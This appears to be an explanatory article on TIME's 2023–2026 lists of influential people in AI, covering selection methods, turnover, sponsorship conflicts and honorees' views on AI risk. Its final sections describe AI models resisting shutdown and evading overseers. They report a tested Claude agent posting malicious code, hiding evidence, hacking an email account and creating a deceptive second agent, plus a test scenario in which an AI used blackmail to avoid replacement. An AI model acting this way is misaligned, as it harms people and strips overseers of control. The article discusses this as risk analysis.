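# The TIME100 AI lists, 2023–2025: who was named and what they have said about AI risk

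## Who was named in 2023, 2024 and 2025?

The TIME100 AI is a yearly list of the 100 people whom the editors of TIME, an American news magazine, consider most influential in artificial intelligence (AI). It is an offshoot of the TIME100, the magazine's list of influential people in all fields. The first three editions appeared on 7 September 2023, 5 September 2024 and 28 August 2025. Company heads and founders fill a large share of the places. The rest go to researchers, officials, campaigners, artists and, in 2025, Pope Leo XIV. TIME calls the people on the list honorees, but it uses the word to recognize influence, not to express approval. Many of them have said publicly how dangerous they think AI is, and a good number hold posts that let them act on those views.

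TIME sorts the names into four unranked categories: Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. Leaders are mostly company heads and investors. Innovators include founders of smaller firms, artists, writers and people who apply AI in fields such as medicine. Shapers include officials, legislators, campaigners and the policy staff of AI companies. Thinkers are mostly scientists. The boundaries between categories are loose. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, was a Leader in 2023, a Shaper in 2024 and a Leader again in 2025, though his job hadn't changed. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator, was an Innovator in 2024.

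A list can have fewer than 100 entries because TIME sometimes gives two people a joint entry. *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* has 97 entries, three of them shared by two people, and *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* has 99, with one shared.

### 2023: the start-up laboratories and the debate on extinction

TIME drew up its first list in 2023, a year of unusual public alarm about AI. On 30 May, hundreds of AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable models. Some newspaper commentators suspected the companies of seeking publicity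 or hoping to shape future regulation in their favour.

Sam Jacobs, TIME's editor in chief, introduces each edition with a letter. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, Jacobs (2023) recalled the extinction statement as part of the list's background. Days after the statement's release, TIME had put online an issue with a cover about whether AI could mean the end of humanity. In March the magazine had also printed an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety advocate, which prompted questions in the White House briefing room. Yudkowsky was named to the list that September.

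AI start-ups and closely related labs dominated the company names on the list. The Leaders category included Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who had just founded xAI. The full list, as the Daily Tribune printed it, had five people each from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and three from Anthropic. It did not include the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, although it did include some of those companies' senior scientists and executives.

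Most of the people on the list who had argued publicly that AI might escape human control held university posts or ran small nonprofits. Hinton, who had left Google that spring, was named a Thinker, as were Bengio, Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised the extinction statement, was named a Shaper.

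TIME gave comparable space to people mainly concerned with present harms, the damage AI systems already do through discrimination, surveillance or exploited labour. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, were Thinkers. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, were Shapers. Both camps therefore have members among the Thinkers and the Shapers.

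Government officials made up a smaller share, and few of them came from bodies devoted to AI. Ian Hogarth chaired the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier" usually refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the moment). Omar Al Olama was the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's minister of digital affairs. Anna Eshoo and Ted Lieu were members of the US House of Representatives.

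TIME (2023) counted 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders on the list, and 41 women and nonbinary people. The executives and founders include the heads of small firms such as Moonhub and Lelapa AI, as well as Musk and Altman. The youngest person was Sneha Revanur, 18, who led Encode Justice, a youth movement for ethical AI. The oldest was Hinton, whose age TIME gave as 76. Jacobs called the group "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind the technology.

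### 2024: the large technology firms and the departures from OpenAI

In his letter in TIME (2024), Jacobs wrote of the "outsize influence" of a few technology giants, on which start-ups depend for money and computing power. Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta joined the list that year as Leaders. Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia kept his place, and the heads of three other hardware suppliers joined him: the chipmaker TSMC, Nvidia's rival AMD, and ASML, which builds the machines that print chips.

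Jacobs's other theme was OpenAI. In November 2023, two months after the first list, the company's board dismissed Altman amid questions about his integrity, but he then returned. Several of the company's leading safety staff later left, and OpenAI responded by setting up a new safety committee. The job titles on TIME's 2024 list show the effects. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI in 2023, was now co-lead of alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, was now co-founder of a new company, Safe Superintelligence. TIME identified Helen Toner as a former OpenAI board member and Daniel Kokotajlo as a former governance researcher there.

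Leike was one of four people from Anthropic. The others were Dario Amodei; Chris Olah, a co-founder who studies the inner workings of neural networks; and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on how the company's models behave. Outside the companies, TIME chose Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models have dangerous abilities, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which studies the likely course of AI development. It also chose Cari Tuna, then president of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of this kind of work. Fortune (2026) counted the grant-maker, now called Coefficient Giving, among the "existential-risk funders". Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

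The officials on the 2024 list had more direct responsibility for advanced AI than most officials on the first list. Gina Raimondo was US secretary of commerce. Elizabeth Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models. The next administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Three people came from the institute's British counterpart. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, had written SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed it later that September. Thierry Breton was the European commissioner for the internal market, and Khan was listed as a competition regulator.

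TIME (2024) counted 40 chief executives, founders and co-founders on the 2024 list, three fewer than in 2023, and said the list included "dozens" of women without giving an exact number. The youngest person named was Francesca Mani, 15, who began campaigning against sexual deepfakes after she and her friends became victims of them. The oldest was Andrew Yao, 77, a Chinese computer scientist.

### 2025: researchers, chips and data centres

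The letter for the third edition, in TIME (2025), opens with the competition to hire researchers. Zuckerberg had reportedly offered some of them nine-figure pay packages, and Jacobs compared the bidding to free agency in professional sport. Two of Zuckerberg's recruits, Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman, shared an entry as leaders of Meta's Superintelligence Lab. Both had been listed before in other jobs, Wang in 2023 as head of the data company Scale AI and Friedman in 2024 as an investor.

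Jacobs also wrote that investment in computing equipment was growing at nearly four times the rate of the economy. Russell, back on the list, estimated that planned spending could reach 25 times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Jacobs thought it was too soon to tell whether this was for better or worse. He named Altman, Musk, who was back after a year's absence, and Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, among those deciding how to spend the money. He also included two officials: David Sacks, the White House "AI czar", and Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission. The same issue carried reporting from Atlanta on the strain that data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, place on electricity grids.

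Five of the Leaders on TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) ran companies that design or make chips: Nvidia, TSMC, Qualcomm, Arm and Mobileye. Among those from China, Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the AI developer DeepSeek, and Ren Zhengfei, founder of the telecommunications and chip company Huawei, were new. The investor Peter Thiel joined the list as a Shaper. Russell was also a Shaper, and TIME now identified him as co-founder of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI instead of as a Berkeley professor, as it had in 2023.

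Jacobs wrote that the volume of warnings about AI had grown along with its use, and cited Bengio, the French minister Clara Chappaz and Pope Leo XIV as examples. The Pope, elected that May, was one of 25 Thinkers, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV listed in Time magazine’s ‘Most Influential People’* (2025). Bengio was on the list in all three years. The 2025 Leaders and Innovators do not include Hassabis, who was a Leader in 2023 and 2024, or Hinton, who had already dropped off the list in 2024.

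The table gives the names that matter most for the argument over AI risk, each under the role TIME attached to it that year.

| Role | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI developers | Sam Altman, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Satya Nadella, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Liang Wenfeng, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg |
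| Chips and investment | Marc Andreessen, Jensen Huang | Jensen Huang, Masayoshi Son, Lisa Su, C.C. Wei | Jensen Huang, Ren Zhengfei, Masayoshi Son, Peter Thiel, C.C. Wei |
| Researchers at AI companies | Yann LeCun, Shane Legg, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever | Amanda Askell, Jan Leike, Chris Olah, Ilya Sutskever | Jeff Dean, Joanne Jang |
| Academic scientists | Emily Bender, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell | Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao | Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi |
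| Nonprofit heads and funders | Joy Buolamwini, Paul Christiano, Timnit Gebru, Dan Hendrycks, Sneha Revanur, Max Tegmark, Meredith Whittaker, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Beth Barnes, Katja Grace, Amba Kak, Cari Tuna | Stuart Russell |
| Officials and legislators | Omar Al Olama, Anna Eshoo, Ian Hogarth, Ted Lieu, Audrey Tang, Margrethe Vestager | Thierry Breton, Elizabeth Kelly, Lina Khan, Gina Raimondo, Scott Wiener | Clara Chappaz, David Sacks, Henna Virkkunen |
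| Others | Ted Chiang (writer) | Daniel Kokotajlo and Helen Toner (both formerly of OpenAI), Francesca Mani (campaigner) | Pope Leo XIV |

### How much of the list changes each year

Few people stay on the list from one year to the next. Nine of the 100 honorees in 2024 had also been on the 2023 list: Altman, Dario Amodei, Bengio, Hassabis, Huang, Leike, Sutskever, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had moved from the start-up Inflection AI to run Microsoft's AI division. Jacobs wrote that only 16 of the 2025 honorees had appeared before.

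About nine in ten names on the list were replaced each year. Nine people on the 2024 list had also been on the 2023 list. The 2025 list had 16 returning names, but that figure counts anyone from either earlier edition, a pool of 191 people. At least five of the 16 had been on the 2023 list but not the 2024 one: Musk, Wang, Russell, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yejin Choi, whose return GeekWire (2025) reported. So at most 11 people carried over directly from 2024 to 2025.

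Most of the people who return run large companies. Ten of the 16 were Leaders in 2025, and all ten ran a company or a major division of one. None of the 23 Innovators of 2023 returned in 2024, and none of the Innovators of 2025 had been on an earlier list.

Jacobs took the 91 new names of 2024 as "an indication of just how quickly this field is changing". Some additions do reflect events. Kelly's institute did not exist when the first list came out, Toner became widely known through the dismissal of Altman, and in 2025 Sacks held a post in a new administration. But the same letter says that the editors looked for "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders", and an editor who wants additions will pass over people who are as influential as they were the year before. Pichai's addition in 2024 did not reflect a change in who runs Google, since he had already run it for about eight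 years when TIME left him off the first list.

Several institutions were also represented by different people in different years. TIME chose Piotr Dabkowski, a co-founder of the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, in 2024 and his co-founder Mati Staniszewski in 2025. Salesforce, the business software company, had a different executive on each of the three lists. An organiser of the African Content Moderators Union appeared in 2023, and two other leaders of content moderators appeared in 2024. From the European Commission, TIME named Margrethe Vestager, then Breton, then Virkkunen, though a new Commission had taken office before Virkkunen was named.

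Counting institutions instead of names would therefore show less turnover, and the figure of nine in ten overstates how fast power in AI changes hands. The preference for new names continued after 2025. In *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI*, Jacobs (2026) again presented the fourth edition as "the best new additions".

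## How does TIME choose, and what are the objections?

TIME's journalists choose the list by asking people in the field for names and then deciding among themselves. Jacobs wrote that for the first edition, editors and reporters spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources, then cut hundreds of nominations down to 100. They interviewed nearly everyone they picked. TIME said in its press release that it had asked "industry leaders" as well as experts, so the companies on the list had some part in suggesting names.

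Naina Bajekal, an executive editor, led the work in 2023. She said her team wanted leaders of the AI industry, people outside the companies who were grappling with ethical questions, and innovators trying to use AI to address social problems. Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed took over in 2024, and TIME said the team also consulted members of the first list that year. Javed has been lead editor since then. For 2026, Jacobs wrote that her team had looked for people who "best represent the year's key storylines" and who, in the editors' opinion, had the most influence on them. Gizmodo's *Guess Who Didn’t Make TIME’s Top 100 People in AI List?* quotes the passage.

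The letters and press releases for the first three editions contain no scores, shortlists or names of nominators. They also don't explain how the editors weigh different kinds of influence or why they drop someone, so an outsider can't check any single decision. Magazines commonly work this way, and TIME doesn't claim to have measured anything.

TIME has also given the list purposes other than identifying the most powerful people. In 2024 Jacobs wrote that the aim was to put leaders like Pichai "in dialogue" with critics like Whittaker. In the 2023 press release, Jessica Sibley, TIME's chief executive, tied the list to a mission of highlighting people who make the world "a better, more equitable place". Editors with those aims will sometimes choose a campaigner over a more powerful executive.

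The State of AI (2026), a website that reviewed the fourth list, objected to the method. It argued that if the editors start by asking established people for recommendations, they partly measure whom the field would like to see recognized. It added that people become visible well after they do the work, so those who will matter most next year are probably unknown to the people recommending names. Consulting past honorees, as TIME did in 2024, makes this worse because people already on the list help choose the new ones.

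The interviews are a partial safeguard. Seventeen reporters worked on the 2026 edition, and The State of AI praised the reporting despite its doubts about the method. It singled out the profile of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's best-known AI scientist, who told TIME that Zuckerberg had phoned him on a Sunday to try to talk him out of leaving the company.

### Musk, Huang and the film stars

The loudest complaints have been about omissions. In 2024 TIME left out Musk, whose company xAI had launched a rival to ChatGPT, and put the actress Scarlett Johansson on the cover among 18 honorees. In the New York Post article *No ‘Time’ for Musk*, Herzlich (2024) reported an uproar on social media, where some users accused TIME of a vendetta against Musk. Users also questioned the choice of Johansson, the Bollywood actor Anil Kapoor and the YouTuber Marques Brownlee.

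TweakTown's *TIME's most 100 influential people in AI list doesn't include Elon Musk* went further and attributed the omission to Musk's support for Donald Trump. It said Musk had the largest cluster of AI chips in the world, which is a fair argument for including him, but it offered no evidence about the editors' motives. It also wrongly complained that Altman and Zuckerberg were missing, though TIME named both in its press release. A year later TIME put Musk back and added Sacks, who worked in Trump's White House. That is hard to square with a policy of excluding Trump's allies, but it doesn't show why the editors left Musk out in 2024. The TIME spokesperson Herzlich quoted spoke only about financial disclosures, not about Musk.

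Johansson's inclusion was more defensible than her critics allowed. She was in a dispute with OpenAI over the alleged use of her voice for a chatbot without her permission, which made her part of the argument over what AI companies may take from performers. TIME had also included entertainers since the first list, which named the musicians Grimes and Holly Herndon, the filmmaker Lilly Wachowski, and Charlie Brooker, who created the television series *Black Mirror*.

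Critics made the same complaint more forcefully when TIME published its fourth list on 27 August 2026. The list left out Jensen Huang, who had been on all three earlier lists and whose company, Nvidia, designs the chips that most AI developers depend on. Gizmodo noted that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $96.2 billion. Zuckerberg and Hassabis were also missing. Gizmodo said Hassabis had recently left his post as chief executive of DeepMind. Benzinga's *Godfather Snubbed* (2026) found that Musk was the only chief executive on the list from the "Magnificent Seven", a nickname for seven of the largest US technology companies.

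Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026) complained that the list left out Su, who runs Nvidia's rival AMD, but included Paris Hilton, Ben Affleck and Senator Bernie Sanders. Nvidia's only representative was Josh Parker, its head of sustainability, whose profile covered data centres' use of energy and water.

The usual answer is that influence can be cultural and political as well as industrial. Jacobs's phrase about "key storylines" suggests this view, and the two celebrities whom critics mocked most had both done work related to AI. Hilton campaigns against sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent. Affleck founded InterPositive, a company that helps filmmakers build AI editing tools from their own footage, and Netflix bought it in 2026 for a reported $587 million. Gizmodo accepted that a general magazine would be interested in popular culture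 but insisted that the chip companies were "the real power brokers".

This answer explains why Hilton is on the list but not why Huang is missing, since the editors included plenty of people from the hardware business. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) includes the heads of the chip firms Broadcom, Micron and Cerebras, a co-head of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and the heads of CoreWeave and Nscale, which rent out computing power. It is hard to believe the editors thought each of them more influential than Huang.

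A likelier explanation is the preference for new names, which Benzinga also suspected. Huang had been on three lists, and in December 2025 TIME had named "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year (Fortune, *Time names the Architects of AI*, 2025), a group that Gizmodo says included Huang, Zuckerberg and Hassabis. But the editors don't apply the preference to everyone. Altman and Dario Amodei have been on all four lists, though in 2026 Altman shared an entry with two OpenAI colleagues. Despite its title, the 2026 list is closer to 100 influential people whom TIME's editors found newsworthy that year than to the 100 most influential people in AI.

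The State of AI made the related point that the single heading "influential" hides how different two kinds of influence are. Liang Mong Song, the SMIC executive, is on the list because his decisions limit which chips China can make, while Hilton is on it because a great many people hear what she says. Both are reasonable subjects for a profile.

### The owner's company

Marc Benioff, who owns TIME with his wife Lynne, is chair and chief executive of Salesforce, which sells AI products and invests in AI start-ups. Each of the first three lists included a Salesforce executive: Clara Shih, chief executive of Salesforce AI, in 2023; Silvio Savarese, the company's chief scientist, in 2024; and Adam Evans, who ran its AI division, in 2025.

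Shih and Evans were both named as Leaders, a category that did not include the chief executives of Google and Microsoft in either year. Salesforce is a large company, and the editors may well have judged its AI work important enough to deserve a place every year. Readers can't tell whether they did, because TIME doesn't publish its reasons and Benioff owns the magazine.

TIME has responded with disclosures. In his 2023 letter, Jacobs said that the Benioffs and Salesforce had invested in AI companies and that TIME had disclosed these investments "where relevant". The 2024 and 2025 letters don't repeat this, but in 2024 the spokesperson told Herzlich that TIME had placed disclosures throughout the list for companies backed by Salesforce's investment arm. Herzlich reported that Salesforce had set up a $500 million fund for AI companies, and described it as a major investor in Anthropic, whose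 chief executive was on that year's list.

Salesforce also benefits from the list more directly. In September 2023 and 2024, TIME held talks with honorees at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. The 2024 speakers included Daniela Amodei, who was on the first list, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. TIME also planned to hand out a special print edition of the 2024 list at the conference.

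### Sponsors and business partners

TIME holds dinners and talks around each list and finds companies to sponsor them. Its press releases for the first three years, most recently TIME (2025), list the sponsors but not the amounts they paid. The State of AI named the 2026 sponsors and described Deloitte as sponsoring the list itself.

| List | Sponsors | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta | Dinner on women in AI, October |
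| 2023 | Intel | Talks on accessible and responsible AI, November |
| 2024 | Cognizant, Northern Data Group | Dinner in San Francisco, 16 September |
| 2025 | PepsiCo, Cognizant, General Catalyst, Qualcomm | Dinner in San Francisco, 13 October |
| 2026 | Deloitte, Booking.com, Cognizant | Dinner in San Francisco, 14 September |

Some sponsors had people on the list in the year they paid. In 2023, when Intel was a sponsor, TIME named Sandra Rivera, who ran Intel's data centre and AI business. In 2025 it named two chief executives whose companies sponsored that year's dinner: Ravi Kumar S of Cognizant, an information technology services company, and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm. Cognizant also sponsored the 2024 dinner and was a sponsor again in 2026.

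This is a conflict of interest. A magazine that needs sponsors has a reason to please them, whether or not its editors act on it. But that isn't evidence that anyone bought a place, and Meta's case is some evidence against it, because Meta sponsored the 2023 dinner and Zuckerberg was not on that year's list. He was named in 2024 alongside the heads of other technology giants, which that year's theme explains at least as well as sponsorship does.

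The State of AI said it had seen nothing to suggest that sponsors affect who is chosen. It was concerned that TIME has built a business on bringing the AI industry together and that the list supplies guests for its events. The chief executives of Deloitte Consulting, Booking Holdings and Cognizant were among the announced speakers at the 2026 dinner, alongside honorees. That year TIME also held AI events in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco, and it plans a leadership forum in Washington for 2027. Companies also get publicity from the list. On the day it came out, the robot maker AgiBot and the image library Shutterstock issued press releases about their honorees.

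TIME also has commercial agreements with AI companies. In the 2025 letter, TIME said partnerships with companies "like OpenAI" had helped make the magazine one of the most cited sources on platforms such as ChatGPT. That summer it launched AI audio briefings with Scale AI, which Wang had run before Meta recruited him. TIME had named both Wang and Altman to the list, and it made Altman its CEO of the Year for 2023.

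Altman would be on almost anyone's list in any case, so his inclusion is weak evidence that the partnership influenced TIME. TIME's coverage is a better test, and the partnership doesn't seem to have made it gentler on OpenAI. According to The State of AI, TIME reported in a long feature published with the 2026 list that OpenAI had spent the year losing executives and dealing with rogue AI agents and a public backlash. The list also included A.G. Sulzberger, publisher of the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI.

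### Countries, professions and critics

Published comment on the balance of the list is mostly about the fourth edition. The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, noted the number of Chinese honorees, who included the heads of ByteDance, Alibaba and the AI developers Moonshot and Zhipu. The State of AI concluded that TIME no longer treats the most advanced AI as exclusively American. It also noted how many honorees now own or run physical infrastructure such as chip plants and data centres.

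The State of AI also noted a change among AI's critics. In 2023, it wrote, the sceptics on the list were researchers worrying in public. In 2026 they included Sanders, Sulzberger and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, all backed by large institutions. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the 2023 list already included a labour organiser, Richard Mathenge, and two members of Congress.

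TIME has become less forthcoming about how many women it names. It gave an exact count in 2023 and said "dozens" in 2024, but its 2025 press release gave no figure. Women are scarcest among the Leaders, where they made up six of 25 in 2023, two of 24 in 2025 and five of 26 in 2026. Part of the gap exists because few women run large AI companies. But the editors also choose which companies and executives to feature, and in 2026 they included Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google's search business, and left out Pichai.

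## How dangerous do the people named think AI is?

The heads of the leading AI developers say publicly that AI could cause human extinction or leave humans without control of their future. By late 2026, Altman and Amodei sounded more worried than when TIME first listed them. Some of the scientists on the lists think the danger is even greater. Other honorees reject the forecast because they expect mainly benefits or because they think the harms that matter are already happening.

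Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Sutskever and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the 2023 list. Huang, Zuckerberg, Gebru, Bender, Buolamwini and Whittaker did not. Musk did not sign it either, although that March he had signed an open letter asking for a pause in large AI experiments. The statement gives no probability, so a person could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

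### The company heads

Early in 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for everyone", a remark repeated in TIME's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Is Pushing Past Doubts on Artificial Intelligence*. Yet in an interview for TIME's *The Leadership Brief* he called himself "very optimistic and prepared for things to go super wrong at any point". He was optimistic because he thought people could adapt if OpenAI released stronger models gradually, giving society time to get used to each one. "We can manage this," he told TIME for its 2023 profile of him. According to that profile, nobody yet knew how to constrain such systems reliably.

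By September 2026 Altman was less relaxed. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reported a post in which he named two outcomes to avoid: humans losing control of AI, and a single person, company or country using AI to gain enormous power over everyone else. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that on 30 November he called for limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at almost everything) may exceed human abilities. Altman evidently no longer thinks gradual release is enough.

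Dario Amodei was more pessimistic from the start. Henshall, Perrigo and colleagues (2023) found him and his sister Daniela notably less outspoken than other AI leaders about the technology's potential benefits. TIME's *Dario Amodei* (2024) reported his fear that humans might lose control of AI smarter than themselves. He also feared that, even before then, terrorists or criminals might use AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

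In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not have the maturity to use it. He also criticized "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Eight months later, he called for a slowdown himself and said the industry had "lied" about the risks for too long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

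Musk has warned about AI since at least 2014, when he told an audience at MIT that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) lists Musk's estimate of the probability of doom as 10% to 20% and Amodei's as 10% to 25%, and gives no figure for Altman. Neither estimate comes with a deadline or a definition of doom, so the difference between them means little, but both men put the risk at 10% or more while their own companies build AI.

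Hassabis has changed his tone the least. In November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, he criticised AI researchers who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material" (Perrigo, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, 2025). Yet in The Guardian's *The great debate* (2023) he said he was "not in the pessimistic camp". *Demis Hassabis* (Pillay, 2024), his TIME100 AI profile, quotes his belief that AI would be the most beneficial technology ever created, but only if people built and applied it in the right way. On a podcast in July 2025 he declined to give a probability of doom, saying only that it was neither zero nor negligible.

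Zuckerberg and Huang have put less emphasis on the dangers. Zuckerberg called doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible" in 2017. His July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence" was mostly about what people could do with the technology, though he conceded that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Huang is more dismissive. On a podcast in January 2026, he said that well-respected people had done damage with end-of-the-world stories, partly by scaring off the investment that would make AI safer.

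### Is talk of catastrophe a sales pitch?

Some critics think the warnings serve as advertising. Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was an honoree in 2023. *Margaret Mitchell Is on the 2023 TIME 100 List* (2024), which reproduces her profile, reports her view that AI is weaker than many people claim and that talk of the end of the world helps the companies promoting it. The argument is that an executive who says a product might destroy humanity is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may mainly notice the claim about power. The warning can also make the company look like the responsible party to put in charge.

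Amodei argues that a company has to build the most powerful models to learn how to make them safe. TIME's 2024 profile of him remarked that this "may be true, but it's also good for business", and noted that Anthropic expected nearly $850 million in revenue that year. Landymore was ruder about Altman in 2026, and suggested that if Altman was worried about the speed of AI, he could do something about it himself.

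Altman and Musk both warned about AI before either had a chatbot to sell, which makes it harder to argue that those warnings were marketing. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk gave his warning at MIT even earlier.

People who gain nothing from sales give the same warnings. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Such a resignation is bad publicity. If warnings of doom helped sell AI, Huang would have as much reason as anyone to give them,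 since his company supplies the chips.

It is harder to judge what the companies have given up because of the warnings. Altman told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable, that he would stop development if he had to, and that OpenAI's share offering would be "ill-timed" before 2027 given the safety concerns. He has also said that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Postponing a share sale is more expensive than giving an interview, but companies also do so for ordinary business reasons.

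On this evidence, the company heads probably believe what they say. A weaker form of Mitchell's charge still holds, because the warnings have not prevented very fast growth, and the argument that careful people must build dangerous AI first is convenient for the people building it. Even a self-interested warning can be correct, so the researchers' reasons need separate attention.

### Why the safety researchers are worried

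Until February 2023, Hinton had always assumed that the brain was better than the machines he and others were building. Then, in what TIME (2023) called a "slow eureka moment", he concluded that digital intelligence might already be better but not yet as large. One of his reasons was that many copies of the same model can share what each learns, while people have to teach each other slowly. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton left Google partly because of this change of mind and partly because of his age.

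The argument he shares with Bengio, Russell and Leike doesn't require a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. It has four steps:

1. Developers can't write down everything people want, so they train a system to score well on something they can measure. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the answers that human raters prefer.

2. The system may learn an aim that earns high scores in training but differs from what its developers intended. Pleasing a rater and helping a person usually go together, but sometimes a convincing falsehood scores better than an honest "I don't know".

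3. Almost any aim is harder to achieve after someone switches the system off or retrains it. A system that can plan may therefore resist correction, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. Russell's illustration is a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

4. Human overseers can correct a system only if they notice the problem and are still able to act. A system more capable than its overseers might hide the fault, talk them out of intervening or get around their controls.

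Hinton focused on the second and fourth steps at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, held from 9 to 11 November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. He compared human oversight of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. He also said that for most of his career he had assumed machines smarter than people would be a good thing, and that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed.

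Each step is described only as something that may happen, and critics can reasonably ask how often these things do happen. Christiano, who gave the lectures, offered an example from a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK government's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainers got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done. According to Field, it also hacked a maintainer's email and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable.

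This is good evidence that a system trained to succeed at tasks will sometimes deceive people who obstruct it. It is weaker evidence for a takeover, because the agent was pursuing a narrow goal that testers had set, and nothing in the account suggests that it sought lasting power. The same is true of the case Hinton (2025) cited in *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, where AI used blackmail to avoid replacement in a scenario that Anthropic had constructed as a test. Hinton concludes that people won't be able to switch AI off, because it will talk them out of doing so. Both episodes fall well short of showing this, though he may turn out to be right.

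Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades. He still has some hope, and in his 2025 essay he suggested building AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby. He didn't explain how anyone would train such a system.

The other three researchers share the argument but differ in emphasis. Bengio told the BBC in 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI, and pointed to signs of deception and self-preservation in existing models. Leike gave his probability of doom in 2023 as somewhere between 10% and 90%, a range that mostly reflects his uncertainty. He left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

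Russell was the most hopeful of the four in 2023. CHAI's *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023), a notice from the research centre he founded at Berkeley, quotes TIME as saying he felt more optimistic than he had a decade earlier. He was optimistic because the alarm of leading scientists had made governments willing to listen. That optimism doesn't seem to have lasted. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he accused governments of letting private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth.

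### Christiano's three years

Christiano gave the most precise estimate of any honoree. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that Hinton now calls inadequate, and in 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. On the first night in Toronto he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by "takeover" he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

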